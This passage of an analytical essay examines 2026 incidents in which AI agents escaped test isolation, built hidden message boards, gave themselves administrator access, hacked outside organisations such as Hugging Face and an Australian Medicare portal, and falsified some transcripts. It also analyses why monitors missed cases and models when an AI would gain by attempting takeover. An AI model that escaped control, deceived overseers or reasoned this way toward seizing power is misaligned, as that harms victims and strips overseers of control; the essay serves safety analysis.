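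OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, study what the agents had done. The three report in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave each other messages, although OpenAI had meant to isolate them. The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days, and about 700 of the agents joined the attack.

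Many of these agents had a task that no model had ever solved. The test had 198 such tasks out of 898, and they made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed. The agents still wanted a passing score. They had worked out how to produce the right answers, but believed that the automated scorer would also check how they had got them. Wijk and colleagues conclude that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answers. As far as the investigators know, the scorer never checked how the agents got their answers.

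The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and looked mostly at the week of the attack. They relied heavily on AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long transcripts. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they say it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where noted.

### What OpenAI noticed first

Agents had begun leaving each other messages two months earlier. On 12 May one of them posted a request for a missing file in a store of software the agents shared. By 26 May some were reaching the internet through the store, and around that time a team at OpenAI noticed both the messages and the forbidden internet access.

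On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alarm. Staff traced it to the hacking test and saw that agents were using the software store as a message board, but the people on call advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the store broke down under the activity, and staff discovered that agents had given themselves administrator access. They took the store offline, rebuilt it with better protections and reported the flaw to the software's maker. OpenAI resumed its hacking tests on 7 July, and agents were back on the internet the next day.

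These repairs made sense as fixes for faulty software. But OpenAI says the leaders who handled incidents didn't know about the message board at the time, or understand why the agents' messages mattered, although other staff had seen the board by late June. So the repairs that followed the first discoveries closed one way out, but the agents still persisted at the same impossible tasks and soon had a new message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says OpenAI missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

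Hugging Face, meanwhile, had detected the intruder. It cut off access on 13 July, according to the summary of the company's account on Dubach's website. On 16 July it announced the break-in and said it had told law enforcement (The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). It later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, but at first it didn't know which model was responsible (Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). On 17 July OpenAI, as a worried customer, asked Hugging Face whether the break-in had affected its data.

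OpenAI began to find the answer after another alarm on 19 July. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face login details among files the agents had stored, and contacted Hugging Face. Hugging Face had already replaced two of those logins because it knew the intruder had taken them. Each company had half the evidence, and they combined it about a day after the alarm. OpenAI told the public on 21 July.

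After that, discovering one effort did expose others. OpenAI removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created and disabled 311 sections of the store that the agents had used for messages. By 23 July, staff reported that they had shut down everything running on that family of research models, but they found and stopped one more version on 29 July.

OpenAI also traced the agents' habits to training, where some had improvised ways to communicate and earned higher rewards by doing so. That gave it reason to suspect related models, and it stopped those as well. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to investigate, after such incidents, whether particular training runs encouraged the behaviour. An answer would help show which other models are likely to share it.

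### The searches that followed

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to begin searching its own records two days later, on 23 July. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which Claude could have reached the internet. By 24 July, Anthropic had found three cases in which Claude had broken into real organisations' systems. Anthropic had told Claude that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding with the firm that built the tests had left the connection open.

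That search missed a set of records. Anthropic says in its later assessment of the incidents that it found a fourth case from January while gathering transcripts in August for METR to examine. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 was responsible.

OpenAI also searched its old records and found that one of its agents had broken into an Australian government portal for statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. The agent had been researching medical spending for an internal test. It had already tried and failed to get non-public data from another health agency, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, a timeline based on documents released to the Australian parliament in November. OpenAI says it found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

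Google's Gemini reportedly got into three companies' systems during a security test in May. bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*, a short Ukrainian news item about the Medicare case, calls this the first known case of its kind, but Anthropic's January case was earlier. The item doesn't say when or how Google found out, so the Gemini case can't help measure spillover.

| Case | Happened | Developer found it | Developer told the victims | Public learned of it | What led to the discovery |
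|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, fourth case | January 2026 | August | By September | September | Collecting records for METR |
| Anthropic, first three cases | April or later | 24 July | 27 July | 30 July | A search after OpenAI's announcement |
| Google's Gemini | May | Not stated | Not stated | By the time of the Medicare news | Not stated |
| OpenAI, Medicare portal | 18 June | By 12 August | 10 September | About 24 September | A search after the Hugging Face break-in |

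People recognised the Hugging Face break-in before the Medicare case, Anthropic's January case and the earliest of Anthropic's other three, although those cases happened first. The break-in led to every discovery in the table whose cause is known. OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search, and Anthropic found the fourth case while preparing for outside scrutiny of the first three. OpenAI found the Medicare case when it reviewed earlier activity after the Hugging Face incident, according to its own account, relayed in Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026).

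This is good evidence that discovering one case can expose others, even at a rival company. But all of these cases were break-ins during tests, so anyone looking for cases like the Hugging Face one was likely to find them. Anthropic's four cases also happened in tests from the same firm, with the same mistake in the set-up. An AI earning money along one route and winning allies along another would not leave such similar traces.

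### How long it took

OpenAI took up to 55 days to find the Medicare break-in, and then at least 29 more to tell anyone in Australia. It emailed its notice to an inbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, checked that inbox once a day. The prime minister's office learned of the break-in nine days after the email. OpenAI attributed the delay in notifying the agency to "validating and investigating the facts", quoted in ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI has since said that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

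On 16 September, six days after the email, OpenAI published reports on six other cases of misbehaving models. It left out the Medicare case, apparently because it handles incidents that affect other organisations on a slower track, according to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*. OpenAI does this for security reasons, and a victim does need time to repair its systems, but other developers and possible victims then wait longest to hear about the cases that involve real victims.

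Anthropic took about three months to find the earliest of its first three cases and at least six months to find the January case. It published the first three cases six days after finding them.

Anthropic's first search took about a day. If old records are that easy to search, one alarm could expose months of secret activity. However, nobody had searched them before, and neither of the two victim organisations that Anthropic managed to reach had detected anything. In another part of the same incidents, a public software library automatically removed a malicious program about an hour after Claude uploaded it. Fifteen computers had already run the program by then, and the removal didn't lead anyone to Anthropic.

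### How much can a search miss?

After finding the fourth case, Anthropic searched about 481 million transcripts. A first scan picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude read those. It found the same four cases and no others that were as serious.

Biologists estimate the number of fish in a pond in a similar way, by marking some, putting them back and casting the net again. If the second net brings up all the marked fish and no others, the pond probably doesn't hold many more. But this doesn't work if some fish always swim below the net. An effort that didn't involve the internet, such as quietly influencing how the next model turned out, would have escaped Anthropic's first scan. Claude might also overlook the same things in both searches.

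Anthropic has evidence that this kind of blind spot exists. It tested new monitors, which read a model's reasoning after the event, on its first three cases. The monitors caught two but missed the one that worries Anthropic most, in which Mythos 5 uploaded the malicious program. The model had written that it was in a simulation, and the monitor treated this as true.

In July Anthropic described its cases as closer to operational failures than to alignment failures, because Claude had said it thought the internet was part of the exercise. Anthropic later reran parts of the transcripts with different evidence and concluded that Claude had tended to explain away signs that the systems were real. It now says it shouldn't have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude said. An operational failure is a reason to check the settings of a particular test, but a tendency to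 explain away such signs is a reason to look at everything the model has done.

A search can also fail because the records are false. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts they checked. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed changed the logs its monitors read. It also says the agents seemed to be trying to fool the automated scorer, with little sign that they wanted to fool people. An AI hiding a plan from its developer would have much more reason to falsify those logs.

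### What can these cases show about takeover?

The agents that broke into Hugging Face were trying to pass a test. Anthropic found no sign that Claude had any goal beyond its exercises, coordinated with other copies or tried to hide what it had done. The Medicare agent was looking for statistics. None of these incidents shows that an AI wants power or would hedge to get it.

The cases do show how people react to strange behaviour. The staff who let the test continue on 27 June had to decide what an alarm meant, and agents plotting to escape permanently could have set off the same alarm. The delays in telling victims also depended more on company procedures than on what the agents wanted.

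It is harder to say how long a deliberate plot would have lasted. Most of the agents made little effort to avoid being noticed by humans, and some still went unnoticed for months, so an AI that tried to stay hidden might last longer. But the tests lacked the safeguards that the companies use in their products, and monitoring has improved since. OpenAI says that its current system would have alerted staff more than a day before agents broke into Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI designed the system after learning what had gone wrong, and the next incident may be different.

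### If many AIs fail at the same time

Searching old records helps only if there is time to act on the findings. In *How Misalignment Could Lead to Takeover*, a talk to other AI researchers, Christiano gives a reason to think there might be very little time.

He imagines a world in which AIs write most of the code, run warehouses and investment firms, and would fight any war. People no longer understand much of this, so AIs also do most of the monitoring of other AIs. A single misbehaving AI isn't a great danger in this world, because the others would oppose it or warn people about it. An AI that wanted power would therefore gain by rebelling only if it expected enough others to join.

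This resembles an army whose soldiers all dislike their general. While each expects the rest to obey, nobody rebels and the army looks loyal. Then a war goes badly, or a few men refuse an order and nobody punishes them. Others conclude that the general is losing control and rebel too, which makes his position look even worse. Christiano thinks AIs could behave well while takeover is impossible, then turn on people together once it becomes possible.

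If Christiano is right, the first rebellion that people notice could already be the beginning of the crisis. News of it might even help the other AIs by signalling that it was time to act. He presents this as speculative, with a probability in the tens of percent.

The Hugging Face break-in was a little like this. On the evening of 8 July, one agent left a message asking for help with an impossible task. More than 50 others joined the discussion within hours, and by the afternoon of 11 July about 700 were taking part in the attack. OpenAI took another nine days to realise that its agents were responsible. But these agents had an obvious reason to cooperate, because they all had much the same problem with the same test, while AIs with different jobs at different companies might have no such reason.

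The best reply to Christiano is that AIs would find it hard to time a revolt they haven't rehearsed. Each AI has to guess when the others are ready, because it can't ask them without risking being reported. Some will guess wrong. Others will want something small, such as control of their own reward for half a minute, and will take it as soon as they can. Christiano says that local failures of this kind would be "a great source of evidence". He also thinks that, if the danger is real, researchers have a very good chance of producing fairly compelling demonstrations of it in the laboratory first.

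The agents of 2026 support this reply, since they broke into real systems for a test score when they had no prospect of taking over anything. But Christiano worries that if developers simply train models not to repeat the behaviour that people caught, the models may learn to avoid small attempts and wait for a big one. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, one of the investigators of the Hugging Face incident calls it a major warning shot, a visible failure that leads people to take a danger more seriously, and adds that it might be the last one we get.

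Early failures also give people time to respond only if somebody recognises them. OpenAI's agents posted their first message on 12 May, 60 days before other agents entered Hugging Face's systems. The people who saw the messages in between stopped the tests only briefly.

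## After a failed attempt, does the next one get harder or easier?

On 12 October 1984 an IRA bomb exploded in the Brighton hotel where the British prime minister, Margaret Thatcher, was staying. It killed five people but left her unhurt. Afterwards the IRA told the government that "we have only to be lucky once, you will have to be lucky always". A misaligned AI that could keep trying would seem to have the same advantage, since people would have to stop every attempt and the AI would need only one to work.

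The boast holds only if the attacker survives each failure, the next attempt is about as promising as the last, and one success is enough. None of this was quite true of the IRA. Police matched a palm print on a hotel registration card to Patrick Magee, and in June 1985 they arrested him in Glasgow with four other IRA members. The group had been planning sixteen bombs, mostly in seaside resorts, and a list the police found led them to one already hidden in a London hotel. The IRA survived, but in 1989 the government put gates across Downing Street. When the IRA attacked Thatcher's successor there in 1991, it had to fire mortars from a van parked outside, and it killed no ministers. Even if it had killed Thatcher in Brighton, Britain would have had a new prime minister within days, and Northern Ireland would still have been part of the United Kingdom.

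### The arithmetic of trying again

Suppose each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, and an AI that fails has a chance s of surviving with enough left to try again. It can succeed straight away, or it can fail, survive and be back where it started. If P is its chance of ever succeeding, then P = p + (1 − p)sP, which rearranges to

P = p/(1 − (1 − p)s)

The table gives the results for a fairly good plan and a poor one, again with invented numbers.

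| Chance of surviving a failure | Ever succeeds if p = 20% | Ever succeeds if p = 5% |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 20% | 5% |
| 50% | 33% | 10% |
| 90% | 71% | 34% |
| 99% | 96% | 84% |

P is also p multiplied by the average number of attempts. With p at 20%, an AI that survives half its failures makes 1.7 attempts on average, and one that survives 90% of them makes 3.6. Proportionally, an AI with poor plans gains the most from being hard to get rid of. Raising the chance of surviving a failure from 50% to 99% makes the better planner about three times as likely to succeed and the poor one almost nine times as likely.

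If the AI always survives, but people learn enough from each failure to halve its chance next time, its attempts have chances of 20%, 10%, 5% and so on. Its chance of succeeding at least once is 32% within three attempts and levels off near 35% however often it tries. If its chances halve in the same way but it survives only half its failures, its overall chance is 25%.

Slower learning sets no such limit. If the second attempt has half the first one's chance of success, the third has a third of the first one's chance, the fourth a quarter and so on, the AI's total chance of succeeding is 46% after ten attempts and 66% after a hundred, and it keeps rising.

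AIs may also improve between attempts. Suppose people halve the chance of success after each failure, but a more capable model then raises it by half before the next attempt. The chance then falls by only a quarter each time, and the overall chance that at least one attempt succeeds is 57%. If more capable models double the chance, every attempt has the same 20% chance, and one will almost certainly succeed eventually. The next attempt gets harder only if defences improve faster than AI capability.

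### Would it be the same AI?

An AI model doesn't usually become more capable by waiting after a failed attempt. A more capable model that could make a better attempt will often be a new one, which may not share the old one's goals.

*On first critical tries in AI alignment* (Carlsmith, 2024) offers a rough test for when several AIs count as one agent. They must be working towards the same outcome in the world and belong to the same line of descent. Copies of a model pass if they share such a goal, as does an updated version that has kept the goal or a new model that the old one trained to share it. An AI from another company that happens to have the same goal doesn't pass, and neither do copies that each care only about themselves. Carlsmith compares this to cloning a person, where the clones count as the same agent if the person is altruistic but not if the person is selfish.

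By this test, an AI could fail and leave nothing behind to try again. If the developer deletes the model, its goal survives only in an outside copy or in a successor whose training it influenced. Retraining may remove the goal or, as Christiano fears, only teach the model to hide it better. The s in the formula is therefore the chance that something with the same goal is left to act on it, and knowing whether a model is still in use isn't enough to determine that chance.

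A developer might also delete a model, train another from scratch with much the same data and methods, and repeat the mistake that gave the first one its goal, so that the new model ends up with a similar one. This isn't a retry by Carlsmith's test, because the old model did nothing to bring it about. People would have to stop the second attempt either way, but the distinction matters to an AI deciding whether to risk failure, since it can't count on a developer making the same mistake twice.

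The new model would also begin without its predecessor's experience. When the police arrested Magee, other IRA members knew what had gone wrong and could avoid repeating it. A new model knows about an earlier failure only if a person or an earlier model has left a record of it. Its training data might include one, because developers publish incident reports.

### First critical tries

Eliezer Yudkowsky makes an argument like the IRA's boast, except that humanity is the side that can't try again. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), he argues that people have to align an AI correctly on the "first critical try", the first time they run one intelligent enough to kill everyone if it is misaligned. He thinks that if people could go back four years whenever an AI destroyed everything, they would work out within a hundred years which ideas were any good. He accepts that they can learn from weaker systems beforehand,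 but he expects their ideas to still be fragile by the critical try, because simple and robust solutions often take decades to find. For example, most neural networks for decades used a complicated function that made networks with many layers hard to train, until researchers adopted a much simpler one that worked better.

Carlsmith accepts parts of this argument and doubts others. A mistake that nobody could learn from isn't always worrying, because it may be very unlikely. Anyone who sips from a bottle of water could be fatally poisoned, but bottles of water almost never contain poison. People also sometimes get complicated things right the first time, as with the moon landing, by practising in similar but less dangerous situations. So he thinks the disagreement is largely about whether weaker AIs are similar enough to stronger ones to practise on.

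He ties the critical try to the moment when AIs first get a decisive strategic advantage, and distinguishes four ways that could happen:

| Kind of advantage | What would be enough for takeover | Could people avoid it? |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI tries | Yes, by keeping the rest of the world strong enough |
| Coordination | Several AIs agree to try together | Harder, because people may need some of those AIs to guard against the others |
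| Short-term correlation | Many AIs seek power at about the same time, without an agreement | Harder still, because cutting off their communication doesn't prevent it |
| Long-term correlation | Many AIs seek power over a longer period, without an agreement | Easier than the short-term kind, because people have time to correct each case |

Long-term correlation is the closest to a series of retries. Carlsmith imagines one AI escaping onto computers in one country and an unrelated AI doing the same in another. If the second escape comes six months after the first, people may have regained full control by then, but if it comes only a few days later, they may face both at once. Two escapes months apart are therefore much less dangerous than two in the same week, even if the AIs are equally capable.

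Carlsmith also notes that there may be no clear moment when an AI becomes able to take over. Each new model may be a little more likely to succeed than the last. People might not know when a critical try was under way, and even if they got one right, they would still face another with a more powerful AI.

*On first critical tries* also points out that people do get to learn from failures that don't end in disaster, including failed takeover attempts. Optimists rely on this point most. *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* quotes several people who agree, including the AI researcher Sam Marks, who thinks Yudkowsky plays down how much people can learn by trial and error when the stakes are lower. Another reply there suggests that AIs may start deceiving people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to improve.

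Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes that developers who can't be sure of building an aligned model might still manage to catch a misaligned one and correct it. The title refers to the barriers along a bowling lane's gutters, which let a child hit something on a first try that would otherwise nearly always miss. If this works, developers can try again after a failure, as the AI can. Each attempt they catch sets the AI back, and they learn from it if they understand what they have caught.

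### Would people act on a warning?

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that extra time alone would help much. On their book's website, *If the story started later, would the world be better prepared?* considers two ways to make the world safer before an AI like the fictional Sable appears. Governments could require every laboratory that makes custom DNA to check that it isn't dangerous, but Yudkowsky and Soares reply that some laboratory might still make suspicious DNA for a high enough price. People could also greatly improve the security of the internet. Simple AIs could repair superficial flaws, but Yudkowsky and Soares think an AI clever enough to fix everything would almost surely be dangerous itself.

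Even if both measures worked, they expect a superintelligence to find another way. It might found a religion, or buy robots and have them build a secret laboratory, but more likely it would do something nobody has thought of. They conclude that such an AI should be stopped before anyone builds it.

This argument is about superintelligence, so it doesn't settle what happens with weaker AIs. If an AI fails, ordinary defences can stop it at least sometimes, and better defences could matter a great deal. But one of their examples should worry optimists anyway. They say the American telephone network is easy to hack in ways that let foreign spies listen to officials' calls, and that regulators are struggling to fix this known weakness.

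Commenting on Carlsmith's essay, a reader raises a related problem, that humans could lose control through a process they are able to stop but don't. A warning shot helps only if people spend money or time on a response and keep it in place after news coverage fades. The break-ins of 2026 have tested whether people will do this.

### The pauses

On 18 August 2026, *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that OpenAI had paused some of its frontier training and moved resources to safety. OpenAI says in *Path to Astra* (2026) that it restarted its largest planned training run ten days later. In early September, *Anthropic follows OpenAI in pausing some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic had also temporarily halted some of its reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards.

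Later that month another OpenAI model got onto the internet without permission, and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models again. It resumed on 1 October, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. On 28 September OpenAI also halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra, at least for a time, after its own researchers raised safety concerns, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. This was probably a bigger loss than a short pause, but a company that shelves a model still has it and can retrain or release it later.

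Anthropic announced a longer delay on 30 November. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the most expensive stage of training, from November to at least January. He said no incident had prompted the delay. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as calling six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

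*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical newsletter post, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date or will see the training begin. The writer still believes that Anthropic moved something, because the company had already mentioned a delay of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock market listing, where a false statement carries legal risk. But Anthropic kept releasing products, including Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. It also continued smaller-scale research, according to UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026).

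A pause makes the next attempt harder only if people use the time to improve their defences. Otherwise the more capable model arrives a few weeks later and faces the same defences. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that a few weeks is far too short, even if the time is used well. His group, the AI Futures Project, which produced *AI 2027*, thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the group wants companies to pause as soon as possible while governments negotiate an international agreement.

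Amodei thinks a full stop is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. He thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it (Mowshowitz, 2026, *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*). If Lifland is right about how long the work takes, the delays of 2026 made almost no difference to the outcome, though they may have made it easier to ask for longer delays.

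### The repairs

Before OpenAI resumed training in October, it blocked its models' access to the internet and had teams of AI agents try to break out, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). The agents succeeded several times by using previously unknown flaws, which OpenAI then fixed. Such tests give defenders a large advantage, because a developer can repeat them as often as it likes, while an AI attempting a real escape may be caught the first time.

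One of the flaws was in Brotli, a data compression tool that many websites depend on, so fixing it also protected people outside OpenAI. Brotli's programmers had corrected the underlying mistake in February without realising it was a security problem. For about eight months, the fix protected hardly anyone because nobody had released the corrected version.

OpenAI says its agents found no way onto the internet that they could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors. This doesn't rule out a harder way. On 22 October METR and Redwood Research reported several weaknesses they had found in OpenAI's internal systems earlier in the year, one of which could have kept hundreds of an agent's actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had fixed all those that affected the safeguards it was using, but METR and Redwood hadn't checked this.

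Anthropic has fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its own systems, according to UA.News. It now trains sensitive models on separate groups of computers, has moved dozens of engineers from improving its models to safety and security work, and is moving more than a hundred other employees. The 18,000 fixes are hard to interpret without knowing how serious those vulnerabilities were or how many remain. The staff transfers may matter more in the long run because those people can keep finding problems, although Anthropic could move them back.

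Repairs usually last longer than pauses because a fixed flaw tends to stay fixed, but companies keep adding new software, which brings new flaws. The ban on internet access is easier to undo than a repair, and OpenAI will have reasons to relax it, because an agent that can't look anything up is less useful for research.

### Investigations, promises and proposed laws

On 29 September, President Trump and six technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an accord on superintelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee, according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026). The accord is voluntary, so a company that finds an audit too slow or too expensive can stop cooperating without breaking the law.

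The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American consumer protection law, does have legal power over the companies. In October it subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*. Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures* says the commission wants documents on the incidents, the companies' safeguards and some of their marketing, and plans to question senior executives. The day before the subpoenas became public, eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI, also under consumer protection law. These cases could make it expensive for a company to promise more safety than it delivers. But they were not designed to decide how securely a company must run its tests, and they may take years.

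Both companies have asked for stricter rules. Amodei wants a law that would require risk assessments before training, outside testing, and independent evaluators working inside each company. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reports that he also wants states to remain free to go further than a federal law in most areas. OpenAI's leaders propose limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence, with safeguards required at each step. *Is AI development outpacing human control?* (Business Standard) explains that they also want common standards, so that cautious companies don't lose out to faster ones. At the beginning of December these were still proposals.

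As an experiment, Anthropic has adopted a new rule that it will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making future models more capable. The rule is directly relevant to whether an AI could pass its goals on to its successors. But *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that the rule exempts safety and alignment work, and that Anthropic decides what counts as such. The exempted work might be more useful to a misaligned AI anyway, since alignment research deals with what goals a model ends up having.

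### Did the next incident get harder?

OpenAI had already paused and strengthened its controls in August, but those measures didn't prevent another model from reaching the internet in September. OpenAI does seem to have reacted much faster than in July, when it took nine days from the start of the attack on Hugging Face to learn that its own agents were responsible. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) dates the September incident to the 20th, and OpenAI's 11-day pause, which ended on 1 October, must have begun at about the same time.

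Other companies' models also kept misbehaving. Engadget reports that in October Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and that one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder. If some of these cases were older and only came to light in October, they are a sign of better searching, not evidence about whether misbehaviour was becoming harder. OpenAI has told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents since it began reviewing its records, but that number depends on how thorough the review is as well as on how many incidents there were.

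These incidents involved different models with different tasks, rather than one AI trying repeatedly, so we can't infer from them whether a determined AI's chance of success would halve after each failure. They do provide some evidence about whether a model survives a failed attempt. Mythos 5 was responsible for the malicious upload in Anthropic's tests, and by November Anthropic was selling Mythos 5.2. The name suggests a close relative, although Anthropic may have trained the fault out of it. Developers evidently prefer to correct a model line rather than abandon it, which is reasonable when the model was only trying to pass a test. If a model had a hidden goal, whether that goal survived would depend on how well the developer corrected the model.

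Only a fairly narrow range of actions has become lastingly harder. An agent that tried to repeat the Hugging Face break-in from the same kind of test would meet repaired software, better monitors and staff who know what such messages mean. People at more than a hundred other organisations have also been warned. But nearly all of these changes concern hacking by models on their developers' own computers. An AI that set out to earn money through an honest business, or to find a politician who needed its help, would meet almost the same obstacles in December 2026 as in June.

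## When would an AI have reason to hedge rather than wait, bargain or back one plan?

An AI that could run several efforts to gain power still has to decide whether to make any. It could instead do its ordinary work, wait until it is stronger, or ask people for a deal. Its best choice depends on what it wants and what it expects to happen if it fails.

### What the AI would have to weigh

Carlsmith compares an AI's best way of going rogue with its best way of behaving. His example is an employee who wonders whether to hack her company's payment system. She has an even chance of getting away with about $10 million, but would then have to live abroad under a false name. Her decision depends on five things:

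- satisfaction: how much she likes her present job and salary
- ambition: how much she wants $10 million that she has to spend in hiding
- inhibition: how much she minds lying and stealing to get it
- her chance of success
- failure aversion: how bad failure would be for her

Failure can take more than one form. If she never gets into the system, she loses little, but if the police catch her, she may go to prison.

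An employer could prevent theft by paying employees more, guarding the money better, or hiring people who hate stealing. Carlsmith thinks AI developers will have to combine such methods, limiting what an AI can do as well as shaping what it wants. Societies likewise make crime difficult and teach children that it is wrong.

Hedging affects several of the five factors at once. Suppose the employee also forges invoices and blackmails a director in case the hack fails. She is more likely to end up with some money, but she may mind blackmail much more than hacking, and she leaves more evidence for the police to find. Similarly, an AI that was willing to break into computers but hated deceiving people would hedge across fewer routes than it was able to use.

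The choice between hedging, waiting, bargaining and backing one plan only matters for an AI that plans and cares about results far enough ahead. An AI that only wants to finish a coding task in the next ten minutes has no use for power that would take a year to acquire.

### When takeover is not easy

According to Carlsmith, the classic argument for takeover mostly avoids these trade-offs because it assumes an AI that could win very easily, "via a wide variety of methods". Since neither failure nor scruples would hold such an AI back, even a slight preference for a world under its control would be enough reason to take over.

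Bostrom once imagined an AI that wants to make a single paperclip and takes over the world so that it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. But the extra certainty would hardly be worth an attempt that carried even a 1% risk of people switching off the AI and destroying the paperclip. The AI would also have to want the world in the condition the takeover would leave it. Someone might gladly accept a prosperous kingdom as a gift but not want it if he had to bomb it to ruins first.

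Limiting the ways an AI could take over also makes its scruples more useful to the developer. For example, training an AI to dislike lying might prevent a takeover if every workable plan requires lying, but it achieves little if the AI has a plan that doesn't.

Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that, if progress is very fast, the first superintelligent AI could take over easily. But he points out that slightly weaker AIs would already have changed the world by then, for instance by improving cybersecurity, and that some of them would be watching the new AI. He is less hopeful that people can entirely avoid relying on AIs' good behaviour, because people would probably need some powerful AIs to guard against the others.

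### Would it want power at all?

Thorstad doubts that an AI would be ambitious or uninhibited enough to disempower humanity. He thinks the usual examples of misalignment depend on very simple systems or on instructions taken absurdly literally. In one, the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a superintelligence that has to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours so it can test more drugs. Thorstad asked GPT-4o whether it would do this, and it refused and explained why.

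What a model says in a chat is weak evidence of what it will do when it has a hard task and the means to cheat. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face even though they had presumably learned in training that breaking into other people's computers is wrong. Thorstad could fairly answer that cheating on a test is very different from disempowering humanity.

Thorstad also criticises how Turner and colleagues, in their formal model of power, count options to conclude that most AIs would avoid shutdown. He imagines Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. An AI can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If shutdown meant going there, the same counting method would imply that most AIs prefer to be shut down, because Dreamland offers so many options. A clever AI would surely see that these states are all much the same, so counting options is a poor guide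 to what it would prefer.

Values aren't formed by random shuffling either. Thorstad would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob her. Swapping those two preferences would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he nearly became one.

The best answer to him is in an essay Carlsmith wrote the year before. Carlsmith concedes that people, himself included, have been too vague about why AIs would seek power, and that having some reason to seek it is different from choosing it overall. But companies want AIs that make long plans to bring about results, and such an AI may see at least some use in controlling the world. If it could take control at almost no risk and by a method it didn't mind, a slight preference for having control would be enough reason to take it.

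Thorstad can still reply that an AI that cares about human freedom would object to the result, whatever the method. Carlsmith's answer also works best for an AI that is almost certain to win, and such an AI has little need to hedge. An AI with reason to hedge must want power badly enough to accept a serious risk of failure, so Thorstad's doubts are a stronger objection to the hedging argument than to the classic one.

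### A case in which hedging changes the decision

Suppose successful takeover is worth 1 to an AI, a failed attempt is worth 0 and lawful cooperation is worth 0.3 (all invented values). An attempt is then better than cooperation only if its chance of success is above 30%. In the earlier model in which one discovery ends everything, the AI had a 24% chance of success with one effort and 34% with three. It would therefore cooperate if it could make only one effort, and attempt a takeover if it could make three.

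If success is worth S, failure F and cooperation C, an attempt pays when its chance of success is above

(C − F)/(S − F)

Fairly small changes reverse the AI's decision. If it expects its developer to respond to failure by retraining it to want something else, it might value failure at slightly worse than nothing, say −0.1. It would then need a 36% chance of success, and three efforts would no longer be enough. Raising the value of cooperation to 0.35 also makes it cooperate. Hedging changes the decision only for an AI that is already close to indifferent between cooperating and making the attempt. An AI that gets nothing from cooperating would make the attempt even with a single effort.

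So far every failure has counted the same. But in that model a single effort has a 56% chance of failing unnoticed, and the AI might then go back to work. The next table values an unnoticed failure at 0.3, the same as cooperation, and discovery at 0.

| Efforts | Takeover | Unnoticed failure | Discovery | Value to the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | – | 0.30 |
| 1 | 24% | 56% | 20% | 0.41 |
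| 2 | 33% | 31% | 36% | 0.42 |
| 3 | 34% | 18% | 49% | 0.39 |

Now one effort is better than cooperation, and a second adds almost nothing. The AI's main reason to try is that it would probably face no consequences if it failed. If people had a 42% chance of discovering each effort instead of 20%, cooperation would be best again.

### Getting rich lawfully

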